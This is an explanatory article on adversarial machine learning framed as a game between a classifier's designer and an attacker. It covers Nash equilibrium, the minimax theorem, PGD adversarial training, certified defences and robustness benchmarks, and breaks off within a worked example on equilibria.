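# Adversarial machine learning as a min-max game: what Nash equilibrium offers defenders and where it fails

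## The attacker, the defender and the game between them

Adversarial machine learning studies machine-learning systems that face an opponent who gains from their errors and can tamper with the data they receive. For example, a spammer rewords a message until a filter lets it through, or a malware author pads a program with instructions that never run so that a detector classifies the file as harmless. Engineers respond with better filters and detectors, opponents adapt to those, and it is far from obvious whether this process ever settles. Since the 2000s, researchers have described it as a game between a defender, who chooses the classifier, and an attacker, who chooses how to alter its inputs. Game theory describes precisely what a player can secure against an opponent who adapts. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only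 their own.

NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning. The game in which an attacker alters a classifier's inputs models evasion, which happens after the system is in use. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, which often requires privileged access. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, by Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, reports that poisoning has drawn less research.

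### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the function's parameters so that its labels match the correct ones as closely as possible on a set of examples. The loss is a number that measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and its average is the error rate. Because the error rate changes in jumps as the parameters change, training usually uses a surrogate loss instead, which is a smooth function such as cross-entropy.

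The designer wants a low expected loss over all the inputs the classifier will meet. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) explains that the designer sees only a sample of those inputs, minimises the average loss on that sample, and relies on future inputs coming from the same source. Even if they do, a classifier can have a low average loss and still be wrong throughout regions of input space that almost never occur naturally, and an attacker can search for those regions.

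In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a neural network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return that label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. In one set, the image-recognition network AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich", and the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

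Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they weren't made for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target.

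Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an input can fool neural networks because the networks behave much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each of *n* input features by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average size *m*, the total rises by ε*mn*. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε, and an MNIST image has 784 features. When the researchers shifted every pixel by 0.25, which leaves the digits easily readable, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images and a neural network mislabelled 89.4%. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer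 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five other attempts at an explanation.

### What a threat model states

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless it specifies the attacks. An attacker who can replace a photograph of a panda with one of an ostrich will always change the label, and the label should change. Security researchers therefore start with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could properly contradict the defender's claim.

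An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or a specific wrong label. Against a malware detector, the only error that usually matters is classifying a malicious file as benign.

Most work on images limits the attacker's capabilities by distance: the attacker may replace an input *x* with any *x′* whose distance from *x* is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The ℓ₂ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ₀ norm limits how many features change, regardless of how much each one changes. In other domains, the change may not need to be small. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a program as he likes provided that it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but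 defend them as a minimum test because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and observe the answers, to white-box access, where the attacker has the complete model and its parameters. White-box testing is the most common choice because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a much older rule from cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The rule allows limited secrets, such as an encryption key, and Carlini and colleagues count fresh randomness among them. A defender may draw a new random number for each input and keep it hidden, so long as the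 attacker knows its distribution, and this matters a good deal when the threat model becomes a game.

### Two filters and two attacks

Describing a game means naming the players, the strategy set of each (everything the player is assumed able to do) and the payoffs from each combination of choices. In the evasion game, the defender's strategy set is a collection of classifiers, and the threat model defines the attacker's. The natural payoff is the expected loss, which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be opposed. For instance, a spammer whose misspellings put off customers is worse off, but the filter's operator gains nothing from it.

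Suppose a mail provider has two filters and a spammer has two attacks. Attack 1 misspells words typical of spam, and attack 2 adds words typical of legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers have used both. The error rates below are invented.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 60% |
| Filter B | 50% | 20% |

Suppose first that each player chooses a pure strategy, meaning a single fixed option, and that the defender commits before the attacker. The attacker sees the filter and plays a best response, the strategy that does best against it. The best response to filter A is attack 2, which causes 60% errors, and the best response to filter B is attack 1, which causes 50%. A defender who foresees this installs filter B and has a 50% error rate.

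If the attacker commits first instead, the defender responds to attack 1 with filter A and errs on 10% of inputs, or to attack 2 with filter B and errs on 20%. The attacker therefore picks attack 2, and the defender's error rate is 20%.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. In spam filtering the defender usually moves first because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, mail services release their filters and spammers can then probe them with test messages. In the example, this order leaves the defender 30 percentage points worse off, the difference between 50% and 20%. Such a difference between the two orders of play is called a duality gap.

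The gap also means that the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Whichever filter and attack are in place, one of the players would do better by changing. If the defender starts with filter A, the attacker turns to attack 2, the defender switches to filter B, the attacker goes back to attack 1, and the defender returns to filter A. Real spam has had a similar history, though with new tricks rather than a fixed pair. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers moved their text into images in 2005, filters began to read text out of images, and spammers then blurred the images with noise.

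A mixed strategy breaks the cycle. It is a probability distribution over pure strategies: the defender draws a filter at random for each message, and the attacker knows the odds but does not see the draw. Let the defender use filter A with probability *p* and filter B otherwise. The expected error rates, in per cent, are

- under attack 1: 10*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 40*p*
- under attack 2: 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 40*p*

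The attacker will choose the attack with the higher rate. Raising *p* lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the higher of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting 50 − 40*p* = 20 + 40*p* gives *p* = 3/8, and both rates are then 35%. Any mixture of the two attacks also gives 35%, because its rate is an average of the two.

The attacker can do the same sum. With attack 1 at probability *q* and attack 2 otherwise, the expected error rates are

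- with filter A: 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 50*q*
- with filter B: 50*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 30*q*

The defender will choose the smaller of the two values, so the attacker wants the smaller to be as large as possible. It is largest, again, where the two are equal, which happens at *q* = 1/2, where both are 35%. The attacker obtains 35% whether the defender commits first to the 3/8 mixture or the attacker commits first to the even mixture, so there is no longer a gap between the two cases. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call this method equalising payoffs.

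The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. Each makes the other player indifferent between the available options, so neither player can improve on 35% by changing strategy alone. This 35% is the value of the game, meaning the defender can keep the expected loss from going any higher and the attacker can keep it from going any lower.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in this way in every finite zero-sum game, that is, whenever both players have finitely many pure strategies. If the players may mix, and the one who moves second knows the first player's mixture but not the draw, then it makes no difference to the expected loss who commits first. Write *L*(*i*, *j*) for the expected loss of classifier *i* under attack *j*, *p* for the defender's probabilities and *q* for the attacker's. The minimax theorem states that there is a number *V*, the value,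 such that

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{q}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,L(i,j) \;=\; V \;=\; \max_{q}\,\min_{p}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,L(i,j).$$

The defender commits first on the left side, and the attacker commits first on the right. The left side is at least as large as the right because the player who moves second has more information and no fewer options. Surprisingly, the two sides are equal.

Roth (2017) gives a short proof in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* using repeated play. In each of *T* rounds, the defender announces a mixture of classifiers and the attacker plays a best response. Because the defender commits first in every round, the average loss is at least the left side of the formula. The defender chooses the mixtures with a learning rule that moves probability away from classifiers with high losses so far. With a suitable rule of this kind, the average loss exceeds that of the best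 single classifier in hindsight by at most 2√(ln *n* / *T*), where *n* is the number of classifiers. The attacker's plays over all the rounds amount to one mixture of attacks, and the best classifier against any such mixture has a loss of at most the right side of the formula. The left side therefore exceeds the right by at most 2√(ln *n* / *T*), and since this bound shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, the two sides must be equal.

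The guarantee depends on the draw staying hidden. Suppose the mail provider draws a filter once, with the right odds, and runs it for a month. A spammer who probes it enough to identify the filter will choose the attack to match, and the expected error becomes 3/8 × 60% + 5/8 × 50% = 53.75%. This is worse than the 50% the provider could have guaranteed by openly installing filter B. The guarantee is also conservative. Against a spammer who only uses attack 1, the equilibrium mixture still errs on 35% of messages, while filter A alone would err on 10%.

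Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, extended the idea beyond opposed payoffs by proving that every finite game, with any number of players and any payoffs, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. But the extension loses much of what makes equilibrium attractive to a defender. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and a defender can compute a safe mixed strategy without guessing what the attacker will do. In general-sum games, different equilibria may give different payoffs, and the outcome can depend on who commits first.

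### From spam filters to neural networks

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) recounts that spam detectors were among the first security tools to use machine learning and therefore among the first that attackers targeted. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Dalvi and colleagues already treated the problem as a game in which each player has its own costs. By 2006 Globerson and Roweis had a minimax version, in which the attacker deletes up to a set number of features from each input and the defender trains for the worst deletion. Neural network researchers took up the subject after Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial examples in 2013, at first with little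 reference to the earlier research. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training, in which they trained a network on adversarial examples that they kept regenerating against its current parameters. They noted that the procedure could be interpreted as "learning to play an adversarial game".

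## Training a classifier against the worst permitted input

### The min-max objective

Three years after Goodfellow and colleagues first trained a network on its own adversarial examples, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the problem that such training tries to solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

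In the formula, *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) is the loss of a classifier with parameters *θ* on the altered input *x* + *δ*, whose correct label is *y*. The set *S* contains the attacker's possible strategies, which for images are usually all the *δ* that change no pixel by more than the budget ε. The maximum is the loss from the most damaging *δ* in *S*, and the expectation 𝔼 averages this loss over inputs and labels from the source 𝒟. This average, *ρ*(*θ*), is the adversarial risk. The defender chooses *θ* to minimize it, which is why the whole expression is called a min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

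The minimum is outermost, so the defender commits first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of the parameters, as in the Stackelberg version of the spam game. The attacker can also tailor a separate change to each input, because the maximum is inside the expectation. An attacker who had to use a single *δ* for every input would do less damage, or at most the same amount.

A low adversarial risk guarantees that few inputs can be changed to fool the classifier. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. When an input is misclassified, another label is rated at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the adversarial risk is 0.1, then at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of inputs have any permitted change that fools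 the classifier, however an attacker searches for it. A high adversarial risk doesn't guarantee that many inputs can be misclassified, because a high cross-entropy need not involve an error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can even miss a change that would have caused an error.

### The linear case

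The attacker's problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the classifier return the sign of *w*·*x*, the weighted sum of the features. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·*x*), is zero when the classifier is right by a margin of at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1.

As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does most damage by shifting every feature by the full ε against the correct label. This lowers the margin by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is

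$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \max\bigl(0,\;1 - y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\bigr) \;=\; \max\bigl(0,\;1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\bigr).$$

Suppose *w* = (2, −1), *x* = (1, 0.5) and *y* = 1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and ‖*w*‖₁ is 3, so the worst-case loss is max(0, −0.5 + 3ε). This is 0 at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 at ε = 0.3, where the attacker moves the input to (0.7, 0.8) and reduces the margin to 0.6. The classifier still labels this input correctly, and the attacker would need ε above 0.5 to change the label.

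The defender now responds at ε = 0.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, taken at the altered input, is (−0.7, −0.8). A step of 0.1 against this gradient gives new weights (2.07, −0.92). The margin on the original input is then 1.61, ‖*w*‖₁ is 2.99, and the worst-case loss is 1 − 1.61 + 0.897 = 0.287. Training on one altered input reduced the loss against every permitted alteration, including the attacker's new best response.

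In this setting the defender hardly needs to simulate an attacker, because the formula turns the game into an ordinary minimisation with a penalty on large weights.

### Adversarial training step by step

Neural networks have no such formula. The loss of a network, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks inside the permitted set, and there is no efficient general method for finding the highest. Mądry and colleagues search for a high peak with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss here:

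$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* measures how the loss responds to each pixel. The attack uses only its sign, moving every pixel by the step size *α* in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies Π, which takes any pixel now more than ε from its original value and moves it back to a distance of ε. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used, applies this update once with a step size of ε. It would find the exact maximum if the loss were linear in the input.

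Adversarial training runs this search inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Take several PGD steps to raise the loss on each image, with the parameters held fixed.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the parameters, and take one step to lower it.
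5. Repeat with a new batch.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a budget of 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255 (usually written 8/255) and seven attack steps of size 2. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% and 3.5%.

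The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. When the researchers trained the network against the one-step attack, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under PGD. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of altered images, and the network had learned to handle only those.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes near the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to one another, but the peaks had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They conceded that isolated higher peaks could still exist.

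The defender also needs a large enough network. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted alterations around each point, rather than only the points an ordinary classifier separates, and this requires a more complicated boundary. Some small networks that learned well from natural images returned the same label for every input when trained adversarially. As Mądry and colleagues widened the networks, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

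The researchers' MNIST network was small enough to inspect. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each one scaled the image and set everything below a threshold to zero. A small change to a dark pixel then has no effect, because the pixel stays below the threshold. But when the researchers built such filters into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

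### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

In step 4 the defender treats the altered images as fixed, although the attacker will choose different ones once the parameters change, so it isn't obvious that the step lowers the worst-case loss. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

Write *g*(*θ*, *δ*) for the loss on one input and *φ*(*θ*) for its maximum over *δ*. Suppose that *g* is differentiable in *θ* with a gradient that varies continuously, and that the set *S* is closed and bounded. Danskin's theorem then gives the rate at which *φ* changes as the parameters move in a direction *h*:

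$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in S^{*}(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where *S*\*(*θ*) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of *φ* is simply the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The attacker's readjustment has no effect on the slope, and the defender can ignore it for a small enough step. The linear example above is a case of this kind.

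Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the worst-case loss, *φ*, falls when the defender steps against the gradient at any perturbation attaining the maximum, provided that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. The original proof shows that *φ* rises when the parameters move along the gradient, then assumes that it falls in the opposite direction. That is true of a smooth function, but where several perturbations tie for the maximum, *φ* can have a kink and rise in both directions.

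Cevher gives a small example in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let *g* = *θδ* with *δ* between −1 and 1, so that *φ*(*θ*) = |*θ*|. At *θ* = 0 every *δ* attains the maximum. If the defender picks *δ* = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step against it takes *θ* below zero, where |*θ*| is larger.

That defender was already at the minimum. The same thing can happen to a defender who can still improve. Suppose, for illustration, that perturbations A and B tie for worst, each with a loss of 1. Under A, the loss rises by 2 for each unit of *θ*₁ and by 1 for each unit of *θ*₂. Under B, it falls by 1 for each unit of *θ*₁ and rises by 1 for each unit of *θ*₂. A defender who trains only on A lowers *θ*₁ by 2*t* and *θ*₂ by *t*. The loss under A drops to 1 − 5*t*, but the loss under B rises to 1 + 2*t* − *t* = 1 + *t*. The worst-case loss rises however small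 the learning rate is. Lowering *θ*₂ alone by *t* would have cut both losses to 1 − *t*.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, a method for finding such a shared improvement. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as collecting a finite set of adversarial examples and computing the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the invented case, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives the step that lowers *θ*₂ alone.

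Exact ties are presumably rare in a real network, but near-ties cause similar trouble because a step of ordinary size can lower one peak and leave another higher than the first one was. The widely separated peaks of almost equal loss that Mądry and colleagues considered encouraging for PGD are near-ties of this kind. Cevher reports the same pattern.

It is unclear how much this harms training in practice. On CIFAR-10, the new method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. PGD still did better for the more usual networks, which use batch normalisation and ReLU, a kinked activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

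The theorem's other conditions fail too, because a network with ReLU units isn't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds a local peak instead of the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore "does not strictly apply", and relies on the observation that training works well anyway. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a badly chosen inner solution can give a gradient of zero, which stalls training. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed the problem of local peaks by applying the theorem to a smaller region where the local peak is the highest point. A step then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region, though the objective is to lower it against an attacker who can choose any permitted input.

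### Attacks and certificates

An attack finds one permitted perturbation of an input, and the resulting loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss for that input. If the attack changes the label, the defender knows the input is vulnerable. If it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, while the same network scored 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

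The error can be much larger. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, measured with the one-step attack alone. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can identify the original digit. Many published defences have failed in this way when tested with stronger attacks.

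A certificate is a calculated upper bound on *M*. If the label is correct even at that bound, no permitted perturbation can change it, including those that no existing attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest available attack.

Training against an attack reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the loss itself may stay high even when the bound is low. Training against a certificate instead reduces an upper bound, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed.

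The simplest certificates use interval bounds. The defender starts with the permitted range of each pixel and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. The result is exact for a linear classifier. In the earlier example with ε = 0.3, the weighted sum must lie between 0.6 and 2.4, so it is always positive and the label cannot change.

The intervals become too wide as layers are added, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how the units are related, and the resulting errors accumulate. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, *x*), and the classifier's score is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But if *x* can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, each unit's output has the same range, and interval arithmetic puts the score anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Since that range includes negative scores, the certificate fails even though no attacker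 could fool the classifier.

A convex relaxation retains more of these relations but takes more computation. The ReLU units are difficult to handle because their output, *z* = max(0, *a*), has a kink. If the input *a* lies between −1 and 1, the defender replaces the kinked line with the triangle around it, given by *z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *a* and *z* ≤ (*a* + 1)/2. Each condition is linear, so standard methods can find the lowest score that satisfies all of them across the network. The real network always satisfies them, so its true lowest score can't be below this answer. The triangles also allow values the network never produces (at *a* = 0 the output could be as high as 1/2, when it is really 0), so the answer may be lower than the true lowest score. In the example with the two identical units, *x* is always positive, so no triangle is needed and the relaxation gives the exact score of 0.1.

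### Randomised smoothing

Both methods need access to the network's internals, and on large networks they give loose bounds or require a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019, and the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, cites it as an example of a defence with concrete provable guarantees.

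The defender takes any base classifier and builds a new one from it. To classify *x*, the new classifier considers all noisy copies of *x*, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ* in every pixel, and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. Let *p* be the probability of that label, and suppose *p* is above 1/2. The theorem states that the new classifier returns the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance

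$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of *x*. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the certified radius *R* is about 0.58.

The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with what the defender knows, which is only that the classifier returns, say, "cat" on a region that captures a share *p* of the noise around *x*. If the attacker moves the input by *δ*, the noise moves with it, and some of it leaves the region. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that among all regions with the same share *p*, the share falls furthest for a half-space whose flat boundary faces the direction of movement. For that half-space, the new share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖₂/*σ*). Any real network keeps at least this share, which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖*δ*‖₂ is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

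Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling, and the certificate therefore holds only with high probability. Suppose the base classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". If *p* were below 0.993, the chance of this happening would be less than 0.1%. The defender can therefore claim *p* ≥ 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which for *σ* = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.62. This takes 1,000 evaluations of the network for one image.

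Although the method uses noise, the classifier in the theorem is a fixed function of the input. Even an attacker who knows everything about it can't change its label within the radius.

The main weakness is that the radius is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A radius of 0.62 therefore only guarantees robustness to changes of up to about 2.8/255 per pixel value. More noise would extend the radius for a given *p*, but it also obscures the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and *p* falls.

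### Robust accuracy since 2017

Most published robustness results on CIFAR-10 come from attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard concentrates on defences that improve robustness empirically, although it also accepts models with proofs of robustness. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, the leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that usually gives a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence, because defenders could otherwise tune their models to AutoAttack.

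In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD, which is generally a weaker test than the leaderboard's. When Bunzel published his count in July 2026, the newest entry was from 2024, so progress seems to have stopped, or at least is no longer being recorded there.

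He also compared each model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Best robust accuracy | Accuracy of that model on unaltered images | Mean cost in accuracy, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.47 points |
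| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The losses in accuracy are approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches on CIFAR-10 gives a loss of 7.92 points, so the substitution makes little difference there. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost about the same amount, with 87.3% accuracy instead of 95.2%.

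The linear classifier suggests one reason why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a feature points towards the correct label by 0.1 on average. An ordinary classifier gains by using it, and a thousand such features together may be very informative. But an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move each feature by three times its average signal, so any weight on such a feature adds more to the penalty ε‖*w*‖₁ than to the average margin. A defender who minimises adversarial risk therefore discards these features and loses the information in them.

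The leading model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. It records the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature over the training set, then blocks variations close to the mean. These small variations carry little information about natural images, but an attacker can use them. MeanSparse adds a little robustness, but most of the model's robustness comes from adversarial training on a very large scale.

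Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far that scale can go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generative models, and fitted a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where *L* is the training objective's loss on attacked test images, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of images. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In their version *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the synthetic images, since better images make each addition to the data worth more. They used the results to balance the size of the network against the amount of data, and their best model reached 74% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous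 record.

Training that model took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With a 10-step attack, which is common practice on CIFAR-10, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster methods exist, but they give up some robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast method on a much smaller network, and the only better result in its comparison came from a multi-step method that used several times as much computation. Without an added safeguard, half of the fast training runs suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while remaining robust to the quick one used in training.

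Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate their formula to predict that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what their best model used. That would take 25,000 of the graphics processors then current about 3,000 years. A forecast over nine orders of magnitude deserves some suspicion, and a better training method would change it. Still, it strongly suggests that more computing power alone won't solve the problem.

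They also showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that people would also score only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer look like their original class. The min-max objective keeps the label *y* fixed for every permitted *δ*, but at 8/255 on such small images that label is sometimes wrong, and the objective then penalises the classifier for giving the answer a person would give.

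## What an equilibrium guarantees, and when one exists without randomisation

Adversarial training searches for the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, which is a min-max solution, the best choice for a defender who has to commit first. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker thinks, because they prepare for the most damaging permitted alteration whether or not anybody would use it. In a Nash equilibrium, the classifier must also be a best response to the attack chosen against it. In the spam game, filter B is the min-max solution in pure strategies but isn't part of an equilibrium, because the provider would prefer filter A once the spammer has responded to B.

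### When the order of play makes no difference

Write *L*(*h*, *a*) for the expected loss of classifier *h* under attack *a*, where *a* specifies what happens to every input. The pair (*h*\*, *a*\*) is an equilibrium if, for every other classifier *h* and every other permitted attack *a*,

$$L(h^{*},a)\;\le\;L(h^{*},a^{*})\;\le\;L(h,a^{*}).$$

The left inequality means that no attack does more damage to *h*\* than *a*\*, and the right one means that no classifier does better against *a*\* than *h*\*. A defender who commits first to *h*\* therefore loses at most *L*(*h*\*, *a*\*), and an attacker who commits first to *a*\* causes at least that loss. Since committing first is never an advantage, both orders of play must give exactly this loss, called the value of the game, and the duality gap is zero.

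Even with no gap, an equilibrium may not exist, because there may be no best classifier or no best attack. A player can sometimes keep improving by ever smaller amounts. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) therefore also defines an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount *δ* by changing strategy.

The following invented game has an exact equilibrium. Inputs lie on a line, with a quarter of them at each of the positions 0, 1, 10 and 20. Those at 0 and 10 belong to class −1, and those at 1 and 20 belong to class +1. The attacker may move any input by at most 1.

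An ordinary classifier can label all four positions correctly, for example by returning +1 between 0.5 and 5 and above 15, and −1 everywhere else. An attacker can make it misclassify half of the inputs by moving those at 0 to 1 and those at 1 to 0. A more cautious classifier returns −1 below 15 and +1 from 15 upwards. It misclassifies the inputs at 1 even without an attack, but no permitted move changes its output at the other three positions, so its adversarial risk is 1/4.

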